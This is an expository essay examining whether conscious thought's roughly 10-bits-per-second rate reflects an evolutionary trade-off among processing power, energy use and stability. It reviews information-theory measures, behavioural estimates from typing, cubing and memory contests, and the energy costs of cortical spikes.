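# Is Conscious Thought Slow Because of a Trade-off Between Processing Power, Energy and Stability?

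## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Conscious thought is slow, at least when measured by the choices it produces. A skilled typist copying a manuscript expresses about 10 bits of information per second, while the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Psychologists have measured human speed limits since the mid-twentieth century, but Zheng and Meister (2024) posed the puzzle in its present form in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They gathered results from typing, speech, video games and memory contests, estimated that most were near 10 bits per second, and concluded that nobody could explain why the rate is so low.

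One possible explanation comes from engineering. A fast machine usually uses more power than a slow one and can be harder to keep stable, so its designer settles for less speed than the parts allow. Perhaps natural selection led to a similar compromise in the brain. The answer depends partly on the evidence and partly on what people mean by "information", "trade-off" and "stability", whose meanings vary considerably in this debate.

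### Counting choices in bits

A bit is the information gained by settling one question with two equally likely answers. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of a thing and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty such questions can identify one thing among 2²⁰, or a little over a million. Zheng and Meister reason that if the guesser wins routinely, the thinker must be choosing from about a million things. The thinker has a few seconds to make that choice, which carries about 20 bits, so the rate is 10 bits per second or less.

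The halving works only when the answers are equally likely. Someone who nearly always thinks of a dog gives away very little by thinking of a dog again. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, handled unequal chances with a quantity called entropy, which measures how uncertain an observer is before seeing what happens. For a set of possible actions *A*, in which the action *aᵢ* has probability *p(aᵢ)*:

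*H(A) = −Σ p(aᵢ) log₂ p(aᵢ)*

Entropy is the average surprise of the possible actions, weighted by how often each occurs, where an action's surprise is the logarithm of its probability with the sign reversed. Eight equally likely actions have an entropy of 3 bits. If one of them happens 93% of the time and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to just over half a bit. The typist scores so low for the same reason. A keyboard of 32 equally likely keys would yield 5 bits per stroke, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, so ten strokes a second yield about 10 bits per second.

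People also make mistakes, and a mistake is not information about the task. Mutual information subtracts it:

*I = H(A) − H(A|C)*

*C* is the context, meaning the task, including the manuscript to copy, and everything the person has done so far. *H(A|C)* is the uncertainty about the next action that remains for an observer who knows *C*. Suppose one of two lamps lights up at random and a person presses the matching key. Before the press, an observer who cannot see the lamps has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the person never errs, an observer who can see the lamps has none, and the press carries the full bit. If the person hits the wrong key one time in ten, *H(A|C)* is about 0.47 bits and the press carries only 0.53 bits. The information throughput is the mutual information divided by the time taken.

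### What the conscious rate covers

This arithmetic needs a task, because the task settles how finely to measure. Zheng and Meister give the example of scratching a toe, where measuring the movement in microns instead of centimetres raises the entropy even though the scratch is the same. In typing, pressing a different key counts as a different action, but holding the same key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not.

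The conscious rate is the information throughput of deliberate, reportable thought and action, excluding the automatic control of the body. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the figure would be vastly higher if it included the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Meister accepts the restriction. He tells Neith in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that unconscious processing could in principle run much faster, but he knows of no demonstrated case in which someone learned or responded that way.

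*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) uses the Rubik's cube to show how much the 10-bit count leaves out. An expert solver makes a few decisions per second about which face to turn or which learned sequence to run. The grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch are intricate and precisely timed, but they add nothing to the count because they carry out a decision already made. On this account, the 10 bits describe the most compressed part of a much busier system.

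The rate also leaves out the computation behind a choice. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of about thirty legal moves expresses about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, even though the player's brain was busy the whole time. Processing power is how much a system can compute per second, whether through fast parts, many parallel parts or both, so a system can have a lot of it and still have low throughput. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore not enough to show that the brain gave up processing power to save energy.

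Zheng and Meister set out to explain the ratio of sensory input to behaviour, about 100 million to one, and they dismiss any hypothesis that accounts for only a factor of two. That ratio seems the wrong measure for a trade-off, because a large ratio isn't a paradox in a system whose job is to discard almost everything. A burglar alarm with a camera, for example, takes in millions of bits per second and outputs one, ring or don't ring. The harder question is why human output is 10 bits per second when 20 or 1,000 might have been useful.

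Part of the answer must concern how much a person can do in parallel, with many operations at the same time, and how much must be done serially, one operation after another. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) contrasts walking, listening to music and looking around, which people easily do together, with solving two simple mathematical problems, which they cannot. Zheng and Meister draw a similar line between an "outer brain", the high-rate sensory and motor systems, and an "inner brain", the low-rate stage that chooses what to do. As Meister points out in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, the gap between these rates would be much smaller if a person had 1,000 parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits per second. The speed of one train of thought is separate from the number a person can have at once, so a good explanation of one may not explain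 the other.

### Trade-offs and the efficient frontier

A trade-off exists when, with the available parts, improving one good property worsens another. In *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (2018), the psychologist Marco Del Giudice and the biologist Bernard Crespi sort such conflicts by four properties of a cognitive system: performance (it produces the right output), efficiency (it uses few resources), robustness (it keeps working despite noise or damage) and flexibility (it copes with varied inputs). They count both time and energy as resources, so answering quickly and using little energy are two kinds of efficiency, which can conflict with each other and with accuracy.

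For example, three bicycle lamps might have the same price and weight. Lamp A gives 200 lumens for ten hours, lamp B gives 400 for five, and lamp C gives 300 for four. Going from A to B gives more light but less battery life, which is a real trade-off. Lamp C is dimmer than B and also runs out sooner. A and B lie on the efficient frontier, the set of designs in which no property can improve without another getting worse, and C lies inside it. C's brightness doesn't explain its short battery life, because B is brighter and lasts longer. The frontier also depends on the available parts, so a better battery would move all of it outwards.

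The same mistake is easy to make about brains. Showing that greater speed requires more energy somewhere in the nervous system does not show that this requirement determined the speed of thought, just as the contrast between A and B does not explain C.

### Two meanings of stability

Control stability is a property of feedback systems, which measure their own error and correct it. A feedback system is stable if it returns to its target after a disturbance without oscillating or running away. A shower at the end of a long pipe is often unstable because each correction is strong and takes effect late. The bather turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further, gets scalded, and then turns it too far towards cold.

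Cognitive stability is the ability to hold a goal or thought against distraction. Its opposite is flexibility, the ability to switch quickly. *Modeling of Control over Task Switching and Cross-Task Interference* (Geddert, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone reading in a coffee shop, who needs stability to ignore the chatter and flexibility to put the book down and answer the phone.

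The two kinds of stability are easily confused because psychologists borrowed their picture of the second from the mathematics of the first. *Stability and flexibility in cognitive control* describes a goal as a basin in a landscape. The deeper the basin, the harder it is for a distraction to knock the mind out of it, and the more effort it takes to leave on purpose. The picture is helpful only up to a point, because a deep basin makes a system's target harder to change, which nothing in the definition of control stability requires. A good thermostat, for example, recovers when someone opens a window and also moves promptly to a new setting when someone turns the dial.

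Even if fast feedback loops tend to oscillate and the mind has to be stable, it doesn't follow that a faster mind would lose hold of its goals, because oscillation is a failure of control stability and losing hold of goals is a failure of cognitive stability. The conclusion might still be true, but it would need its own evidence. Even the familiar conflict between cognitive stability and flexibility is not strict. Geddert and colleagues fitted four models to two sets of task-switching data. The models that put stability and flexibility at opposite ends of one scale failed to reproduce key patterns in people's behaviour. The model that predicted best treats them as distinct abilities that trade off to a degree that varies with the person and the situation.

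### The trade-off explanation and its four rivals

According to the trade-off explanation, evolution could have produced brains capable of faster deliberate thought, but they would have used more energy or been less stable, and the extra speed would not have made up for this. *Less is More* (2025) states that severe energy constraints limit how much people can hold in working memory and how fast their nerve cells operate, and that people cope by breaking hard problems into simpler ones. Zheng and Meister note that gathering information helps an animal survive but processing it uses up food, and they say it is an open question how different lineages balanced the two.

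Perhaps 10 bits per second is simply enough. Zheng and Meister call this answer "tautological" but add that human ancestors settled in a niche where the world changes slowly enough for them to survive, much as snails settled in a slower one, and that even people need the full 10 bits only in the worst moments. This answer is similar to the trade-off explanation, but the two differ on how much a faster thinker would have gained. If faster thinking would have brought no benefit, even a tiny drawback would have kept speed down, so the size of the drawback explains very little. But if the benefit would have been large, only a large drawback can explain why people lack the speed.

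The limit may instead be inherited from early nervous systems, which steered animals towards food. An animal is in one place, so it needs to choose only one direction at a time. On this view, human thought reuses the machinery for steering and still does one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister point to memory champions, who store strings of digits by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood. That is suggestive, but the trick might be just as useful if the limit had another cause. Unlike the other explanations, this one allows the limit to survive even where removing it would take few resources and be valuable, because evolution modifies existing brains rather than starting again.

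Psychologists have long tended to attribute the slowness of thought to a bottleneck, some central resource for which thoughts must compete, but nobody has identified that resource. Meister, in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, calls the literature "almost comically unspecific" about what it is. A shortage of nerve cells looks unlikely, since by Zheng and Meister's count the human prefrontal cortex, a region central to planning and control, has enough of them to run 5,000 fruit flies. A bottleneck also answers a slightly different question from the other explanations. It would explain how the brain limits the pace of thought, but not why evolution never widened the bottleneck. Widening it might take too much energy or make the brain too unstable, in which case the bottleneck and the trade-off are both real.

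Finally, the slow rate may be partly an artefact of measurement. As Jiang's point about the cube illustrates, the number depends on which differences in behaviour count. The economist Colin Camerer also suggests to Neith that experiments may fail to draw out what the inner brain can do. Zheng and Meister have a similar worry about recordings of nerve cells, since a monkey's brain activity will look simple if it only ever moves a lever in a few directions. That worry affects estimates of how much the inner brain is doing, but not the measured rate of behaviour. To explain the slow rate entirely as an artefact, someone would have to find a large stream of deliberate choices that the tasks miss.

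### Four tests

*Does faster thought use more energy or reduce stability?* The trade-off explanation needs evidence that energy use rises or stability falls as thought gets faster, preferably with a number, such as the extra energy used per extra bit. Showing that the brain uses a lot of energy is not enough, because it could do so at any speed. For stability, the evidence must also identify which kind is reduced.

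*Does the trade-off limit conscious thought at its observed rate?* A trade-off explains the rate only if it stops the system from going faster than it does. A car uses more fuel at high speed, but fuel use does not explain why a car in a traffic jam moves at walking pace. Likewise, if doubling the conscious rate from 10 to 20 bits per second would take a trivial amount of energy, then energy did not fix the rate, however steeply energy use rises at 10,000 bits per second.

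*Does the brain sit near the frontier?* A brain like lamp C could be faster without giving anything up, so no trade-off would explain its slowness. Zheng and Meister's estimates for memory seem to show this kind of slack. The connections between nerve cells could store up to 50 terabytes, while a lifetime of learning plus the whole genome comes to about 5 gigabytes, about ten thousand times less. But they also note that the spare room may let the brain use inefficient storage methods, which could be the only ones living cells can manage. The test is weak here because someone defending a design as efficient can usually think of one more property it might provide, so the properties have to be named before anyone looks at the result.

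*Does behaviour shift when the trade-off changes?* If people weigh benefits against drawbacks, changing either should change what they do. In *Balancing Cognitive Flexibility and Stability* (Held, Goris and Braem, 2026), people sorted words either by the size of the thing named or by whether it was alive. In some blocks a correct answer earned more when the task had just changed, and in others when it had stayed the same. Participants then chose their task freely, without rewards, and the 412 people in the analysis switched more often if switching had earned more before. This habit was hard to unlearn when the researchers reversed the rewards.

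That is good evidence that people adjust the balance between cognitive stability and flexibility, but it isn't evidence about speed, because the experiment gave no one the chance to trade anything for faster thought. If people could think faster whenever the stakes rose, and tired or faltered in proportion, that would strongly support the trade-off explanation. If they couldn't, that would be weaker evidence against it, because evolution might have fixed the balance in the brain long ago, so that laboratory rewards can't change it.

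## How slow is conscious thought, and does the figure of 10 bits per second hold?

Psychologists began measuring human choices in bits within a few years of Shannon's 1948 paper on information theory. In 1952 the British psychologist William Edmund Hick had people watch a set of two to ten lamps, which flashed in random order, and press the key that matched each flash. They took a few hundred milliseconds, and more lamps made them slower, but only logarithmically: going from four lamps to eight added about as much delay as going from two to four. *Interactive Inference* (2025), a paper on how people use computers, counts Hick's law among the basic rules of that field:

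*RT = b log₂(n + 1)*

*RT* is the reaction time, *n* is the number of alternatives and *b* is the time a person needs for each bit. The American psychologist Ray Hyman repeated the experiment in 1953 and plotted reaction time against bits. The points formed a straight line. Zheng and Meister give the rate as 5 bits per second, which means each extra bit took about a fifth of a second.

Paul Fitts applied the same idea to movement in 1954. His participants moved a forearm quickly between targets, and he measured the difficulty of each movement in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of twice the distance divided by the width of the target. A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂ 16, or 4 bits, so someone who hits it every 0.4 seconds is working at 10 bits per second. Fitts's practised participants reached 10 to 12 bits per second in four tasks, and later experiments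 with other demands on speed and accuracy also gave about 10.

Other early estimates were higher. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1957 figure of about 40 bits per second for reading, and a range of 2 to 60 for attention, decisions, perception, movement and language. In the 1980s Zimmermann drew up a table, which the writer Tor Nørretranders later popularized, that lists 10 million bits per second for vision, 1 million for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, 1,000 for taste, and at most about 40 for conscious processing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reproduces these figures.

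Numbers like these still appear. *You Are in Control of Your State* (2026) puts conscious output at 40 to 60 bits per second and the gap between input and output at nine orders of magnitude. But it measures input in nerve firings and output in bits, so the ratio doesn't mean much. Zheng and Meister contributed a single scale for many different activities, with the task determining what counts as a choice.

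### The typist, the cube and the cards

The typist's rate of 10 bits per second assumes a speed of 120 words per minute. At 5 characters per word, that is ten keystrokes a second, each carrying about 1 bit. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. That is equivalent to about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

The figure of 10 bits per second depends mostly on the estimate of 1 bit per character, which comes from Shannon's 1951 work on how predictable English is. Typists slow down drastically when copying random letters, so they evidently rely on the predictability that the calculation discounts. The 10 bits per second is also for an unusually fast typist. The New York Times reports that Finnish researchers found that 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 51 words per minute, which by the same arithmetic is only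 about 4 bits per second.

The low figure might reflect how fast people move their fingers rather than how fast they think. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information first and move afterwards. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds, of which he spent about 5.5 on inspection. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵. (Zheng and Meister's text has 10¹⁶, evidently a slip, since their 2⁶⁵ is right.) Cherry therefore took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. He carried out the solution in about 7 seconds, and Zheng and Meister note that blindfolded cubers generally divide their time about equally between inspecting and moving. If slow hands were holding back a much faster mind, inspection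 should take only a small fraction of the time.

The cuber also has to remember the cube, so memory might be the limit. In the memory sport Speed Cards, a contestant studies a shuffled deck and then recalls its order, starting five minutes after the deck first appears. The first card could be any of 52, the next any of the remaining 51, and so on, which gives 52! possible orders. That is about 2²²⁶, or 226 bits of information. The record holder in 2018 inspected the deck for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second, or about four cards a second. Holding the information for 300 seconds instead of about 10 did not lower the rate.

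In a third contest, 5 Minute Binary, contestants study a page of ones and zeros for five minutes and then write down what they remember. The record is 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits per second. These figures are all records, set by exceptional people on their best day after years of practicing tricks for that particular material, so they are good evidence for an upper limit but not for what most people do.

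### A table with a tenfold spread

Zheng and Meister list twelve activities:

| Activity | Bits per second | What the count treats as a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | each digit |
| Pressing the key for a lamp | about 5 | which lamp flashed |
| Tetris | about 7 | where to put each piece |
| Typing English | 10 | each letter, at 1 bit |
| StarCraft, a fast strategy game | 10 | each action, at 1 bit |
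| Moving an arm between targets | 10–12 | where the arm lands |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | the arrangement of the cube |
| Listening to English | about 13 | each letter, at 1 bit |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | the order of the cards |
| Reading English | 28–45 | each letter, at 1 bit |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | each syllable |
| Recognising objects in a brief display | 30–50 | which objects the viewer names |

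The entries run from about 5 to 50 bits per second, and they are less exact than they look. In Tetris, a T-shaped piece can go into 36 positions, so each placement carries at most log₂ 36, or 5.2 bits, and the best players place three or four pieces a second. Information from successive choices adds up, so the upper bound should be 16 to 21 bits per second. The published figure of 7 comes from multiplying 36 by the number of pieces per second before taking the logarithm. For StarCraft, Zheng and Meister's appendix calculates 16.7 bits per second at the height of battle, while their table gives 10. Both figures assume that each action carries 1 bit, the value for an English letter.

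The object-recognition entry comes from an experiment that George Sziklai published in 1956. He showed 50 people a frame of 16 line drawings for half a second. All of them recognised at least one object, most recognised two, and one person recognised three. If each object comes from a vocabulary of a thousand nouns, naming it conveys about 10 bits, so recognising two in half a second gives about 40 bits per second. Zheng and Meister credit each object with 20 bits, which would be the correct figure for two objects. The 40-bit rate counts only the time the picture was visible. The viewers presumably kept working after it disappeared, and including that time would lower the rate.

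Zheng and Meister allow for an error of a factor of two in either direction and call the results "remarkably concordant". That is fair if the aim is to explain a ratio of a hundred million. The spread is more of a problem for the trade-off explanation, because the table would support both an energy calculation that predicted 8 bits per second and one that predicted 40.

### Why speech and reading score higher

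Speech and reading have the highest figures among everyday activities, and in both cases much of the excess over 10 bits per second comes from the method of counting. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* describes how the speech researchers reached 39 bits per second. They estimated how hard it is to guess the next syllable in each of 17 languages, which came to between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, and multiplied by the number of syllables per second. Languages with more information per syllable tend to use fewer syllables per second, so the information rates were all nearly the same. To reach 39 bits per second, a speaker would need about five syllables a second at 8 bits each, or about eight at 5 bits each.

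Syllables are much easier to guess in context, however, and the method ignores much of that context. Zheng and Meister point out that the real rate must therefore be lower. They count 1 bit per letter of spoken English, which gives 13 bits per second at 160 words per minute, the recommended pace for a narrator. By this count, a speaker would have to talk at about 470 words per minute to reach 39 bits per second. The difference between 13 and 39 therefore comes mostly from how the information is counted. Xie and Alanwar cite larger figures from Adam Weisser's work on hearing. One ear receives 705,600 bits per second of sound at CD quality, and a telephone can compress speech to fewer than 24,000 bits per second and keep it intelligible.

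Reading is similar. Zheng and Meister calculate its speed from the 200 to 250 milliseconds the eye rests on one spot and the 7 to 9 letters it covers there. This gives 28 to 45 letters per second, or 28 to 45 bits per second at 1 bit per letter. Measured reading speeds are lower. Xie and Alanwar cite an average of 238 words per minute for non-fiction, which is about 20 bits per second at 5 letters per word. Estimates are much higher when they ignore how predictable letters are. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) puts reading at 190 bits per second by counting 8 bits per letter, as a computer file might. At 1 bit per letter, the same reader, at 4 words per second, would take in 24 bits per second.

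Some of the difference is probably real. Reading needs no movement of the hands or mouth, and skimming past a word doesn't show that the reader made any choice about it, whereas a typist's mistakes show up on the page. Zheng and Meister mention speed readers who get through 700 words per minute, about 60 letters per second, but understand less of the text. Subtracting what they missed should bring the rate well below 60, though nobody seems to have calculated this precisely.

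The best candidate for a deliberate rate far above those in the table comes from one person in a 1970 experiment. She viewed a field of 100 × 100 random dots with one eye for two minutes and a matching field with the other eye on a different day. She reported seeing the shape in depth that appears when such a pair is viewed together. This would have required storing about 10,000 bits in 120 seconds, or 83 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the result because the brain merges the signals from the two eyes at an early stage of vision and because no confirming report followed. They add that someone with that ability should win every memory contest.

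### The hundred-million ratio divides two different things

The sensory half of Zheng and Meister's ratio starts with the cones, the cells that the eye uses in daylight. The voltage of a cone can range over about 100 millivolts and carries about 1 millivolt of noise, and the signal can change about 20 times per second. For a channel with this kind of noise, the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate:

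*C = W log₂(1 + S/N)*

*W* is the bandwidth, here 20 per second, and *S/N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Power is proportional to the square of voltage, so a voltage ratio of 100 gives a power ratio of 10,000. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 13.3, and multiplying by 20 gives roughly 270 bits per second for one cone. The 6 million cones in one eye therefore transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide by 10 bits per second to get what they call the sifting number, 10⁸.

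The ratio depends heavily on where along the pathway one measures the input. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each sent 50 spikes (electrical pulses) per second at 2 bits per spike, together they could carry up to 100 million bits per second, but fibres fire that fast only under particularly strong stimulation. Xie and Alanwar cite recordings from the guinea pig's retina that came to about 875,000 bits per second, or roughly 10 million when scaled up to a human eye. Dividing 10 million by 10 bits per second gives a ratio of one million instead of a hundred million.

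The two numbers also measure different things. The 1.6 billion is a capacity, the most that the cones could transmit if the light on each of them varied in the ideal way, independently of its neighbours. Light in real scenes doesn't vary like this. A white wall, for example, puts nearly the same light on thousands of neighbouring cones, and if it is still, that light barely changes from one moment to the next. The typist's 10 bits per second is the rate at which she actually conveyed information. Zheng and Meister explain the distinction in an appendix and say that both people and nerve cells rarely run at capacity in normal life, but their headline ratio compares a capacity with an actual rate.

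The two halves of the ratio also follow different rules about noise. The typist's rate includes only differences that matter to the task, while the cones' rate includes every voltage that can be distinguished from noise, useful or not. If the eye's rate also included only what matters to the task, the letters a typist reads each second would carry the same 10 bits as the letters she types, and the ratio would be 1.

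The brain's filtering is still not trivial, because the visual system has to find those letters in the image, which it does without apparent effort. But the ratio is a weak test of any theory if it can change from a hundred million to a million depending on where it is measured. The drop from each stage of the visual pathway to the next may be more informative than the total.

### A laboratory estimate of mental control

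Wu and colleagues tried to measure the limit more directly. They studied cognitive control, the ability to select what matters and ignore what conflicts with it. Thirty adults saw one, three or five arrows for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. A pattern of diamonds then covered the arrows to prevent further viewing, and the participants pressed a button to show which way most of the arrows had pointed.

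When all the arrows agreed, people were right at least 95% of the time, even at the shortest exposure. When three arrows pointed one way and two the other, they were right 56% of the time after a quarter of a second, barely better than guessing, and 75% after two seconds. To estimate capacity, Wu and colleagues assumed that people look at random groups of three arrows until they find a group that agrees. With a three-to-two split, only one of the ten possible groups agrees, so a person has to scan 30 arrows on average, and log₂ 30 is 4.9 bits. The scanning speed that best reproduced the participants' accuracy in every condition was 3.45 bits per second. Individual scores ranged from 1.00 to 4.55 and agreed well between the two sessions.

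That estimate for the core of conscious thought can't be compared directly with Zheng and Meister's figure, which is about three times as large, because the units differ. Wu and colleagues define capacity as the logarithm of the number of arrows scanned per second, so a capacity of 3.45 means 2³·⁴⁵, or about 11, arrows per second. If each arrow carries the 1 bit of its direction, as they assume in two of their alternative models, the participants were processing about 11 bits per second. On this reading, the experiment fits the rest of the table quite well.

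This estimate is still indirect. A left-or-right button press conveys at most 1 bit per trial, and the scanning rate is inferred from a model of how people look at arrows. The model also predicted that people would do better with two arrows against one than with four against one, but they did worse. Wu and colleagues expect a similar capacity in other areas, such as language, but they tested only arrows.

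### The objection from movement

The most serious published challenge is *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, a Comment that Sauerbrei wrote with J. Andrew Pruszynski for *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate cognition but deny that it holds for the unconscious control of movement, which they argue engages most of the nerve cells in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information throughput.

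The objection is valid, because Zheng and Meister do not always restrict their claim to conscious tasks. Their abstract gives 10 bits per second as the throughput "of a human being", and they later include "motor function" under the same speed limit. Fitts's tasks don't support so wide a claim, because they measure how fast a person can aim one arm at a target and leave out the control needed to hold up the head and torso at the same time.

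Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the subject, roughly estimates that body movement carries 465 bits per second. It assumes 14 major groups of joints, each in one of 10 positions, sampled 10 times a second. Each group then contributes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, per sample, which gives 46.5 bits for each posture. The company notes that many joints can move much more finely than this, which would raise the figure, and that the body's mechanics rule out many combinations, which would lower it.

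The figure of 465 is not a throughput by the standard that gives the typist 10 bits per second. The sum assumes that every joint could be in any position a tenth of a second from now, regardless of where it is and what the other joints are doing. But a walking person's posture is highly predictable, because each step looks much like the last. The sum also ignores the task the person is performing. A fair measurement would need something like unpredictable pushes to a standing person, and a calculation of how much information the muscles' corrections carry about the pushes. Without such a measurement, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's claim is plausible, but the actual rate is unknown.

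Zheng and Meister do answer a different objection about unconscious processing, that the brain absorbs huge amounts of visual detail without our noticing. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes. If the kittens' brains adapted completely to seeing only lines within a 40-degree range out of 180, they had learned log₂ (180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a reasonable reply about learning, since it shows that a large change in the visual system's wiring need not involve much information. It doesn't address balance or walking, where the question is how quickly the brain uses information rather than how much it retains.

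The objection matters for the trade-off explanation even without a number. Conscious choice and posture control use the same kinds of nerve cell and the same fuel. If posture control is much faster, an explanation based on nerve cells being generally slow or using a lot of energy must also account for why this limits deliberate thought but not posture control.

### What brain implants can test

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a machine, without hands or voice, so it could test whether slow muscles are hiding faster thought. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, has said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because communicating through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

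Zheng and Meister cite an implant study from 2021 that decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one from 2023 that decoded intended speech at up to 62 words per minute, or about 5 bits per second by the same arithmetic as for typing. Devices worn outside the skull can be slower still. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that, on a pointing test like Fitts's, people reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with the Brainfingers device. These results matter to patients who cannot move or speak, but they can't reveal hidden fast thought, because the devices are slower than an ordinary hand.

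A Paradromics conference poster (2026) reports a much higher information transfer rate, above 200 bits per second, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The poster defines that rate as a measure of how fast and accurately the equipment decodes neural signals. The figure therefore describes the channel between the nerve cells and the computer, not how fast a person can choose.

Jiang explains why the two rates might continue to differ as implants improve. A device with more electrodes can read more of the brain's activity, including words the user is only imagining, reading silently or trying to suppress. The user has to select or confirm these words before they count as something the user said. Software that predicts the next words can reduce the number of confirmations, and Jiang counts this as a real gain in communication. The gain would be smaller in bits, though, because predictable words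 carry little information.

Jiang leaves open whether an inner stream of plans or meanings runs faster than anything people express, since every estimate so far comes from people using their natural bodies. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, is more pessimistic, telling Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could overcome the limit. An implant user who sustained 100 bits per second of confirmed, correct choices would prove him wrong. Implants that only match a good typist don't settle whether the limit can be overcome.

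### The figure to use

Skilled people make deliberate, reportable choices at roughly 10 bits per second, with a plausible range of about 5 to 50 depending on the task and on how one counts. Ordinary people at ordinary tasks are often nearer 5, as the average typist is. An explanation of slow thought should therefore account for this range rather than the exact figure of 10.

The estimate for sensory input is less certain. Measurements of the eye's output support a ratio of about a million to one between sensory input and conscious thought. The often-quoted ratio of a hundred million to one is based on what the cones could carry under ideal conditions. The rate for unconscious movement is probably much higher than 10 bits per second, but no one has yet given a figure that would hold up if information were counted the way it is for typing.

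## How does the cost of energy limit the speed of nerve cells?

A nerve cell is like a battery that runs down a little whenever it signals. Pumps in its membrane push sodium ions out and bring potassium ions in, which leaves the inside negative. When the cell fires a spike, channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in, potassium flows out, and the pulse travels along the axon, the thin fibre that leads to other cells. The axon ends at synapses, junctions where the spike triggers the release of a chemical messenger. The messenger opens channels in the next cell, so sodium flows into that cell too. The ion imbalance created by the pumps drives these flows, so they need no fuel. Pumping the ions back afterwards uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three sodium ions removed.

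Every extra spike therefore uses extra fuel, and researchers can estimate how much from the sodium that enters.

### The energy budget of the cortex

Attwell and Laughlin (2001) added up these flows for the grey matter of rodents, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses. They attributed 47% of the signalling energy to spikes, 34% to the currents that spikes set off in receiving cells, 13% to keeping cells charged at rest and 3% to recycling the chemical messenger. They assumed that a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium, but the factor was about 1.24 in later recordings from cortical cells, which lowers the estimated share for spikes. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, attribute 57% to excitatory currents in receiving cells and 23% to spikes.

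In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) scaled the rodent figures up to the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. A human cortical cell has longer fibres than a rat's and makes about 17,500 synaptic contacts, so each spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. About 52% of this ATP goes to restoring the receiving cells and 33% to restoring the axon.

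Lennie then used the cortex's energy supply to estimate how often its nerve cells can fire. The human cortex takes in enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute. Nearly half goes to upkeep unrelated to signalling, and another 38% keeps nerve cells and their supporting cells charged at rest. About 13% is left for spikes. Divided among 19 billion cells, that is enough for 0.16 spikes per second in each, or about one spike every six seconds.

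The estimate is rough, but it is hard to raise by much. When Lennie set several uncertain quantities together to values that favour more spiking, the rate rose only to 0.94 spikes per second. The newer sodium factor would lower his figure for the energy per spike by about a quarter, which also changes the rate little. One spike uses only about a quarter of a billionth of a joule, but the cell's energy supply is small too. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) puts the total energy use of a human cortical cell at 1.9 billion molecules of ATP per second, less than Lennie's figure for a single spike.

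Even when the average firing rate is low, a few cells can fire fast while the others stay nearly silent. Lennie calculates that the energy supply lets one in 312 cortical cells send a strong signal, defined as ten spikes in a fifth of a second, at any moment. If every cortical cell averaged 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and at 13 per second it would need more than the whole body uses.

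### Computing and communicating

Much of this energy moves signals from place to place without changing what they represent. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, tried to separate this communication from computation. A cell in the visual cortex that fires when a horizontal bar appears is computing, whereas the optic nerve, which carries signals unchanged from the eye to the brain, is only communicating. A later version of the analysis, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimates that the cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, 35 times as much. Both are small parts of the familiar 20-watt figure, which measures the glucose available to the whole brain.

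In a commentary reprinted in Vocal's *brain power*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian explains how Levy and Calvert separate the energy used for computation from the energy used for communication. Levy and Calvert treat each cell as estimating something from its inputs and expressing the estimate in the time between its spikes. Computation covers the pumping that reverses the excitatory currents the cell receives during that interval. Communication covers the spikes, the resting charge of the axons and the recycling of the messenger. A further 27% of the cortex's energy goes to growing synapses.

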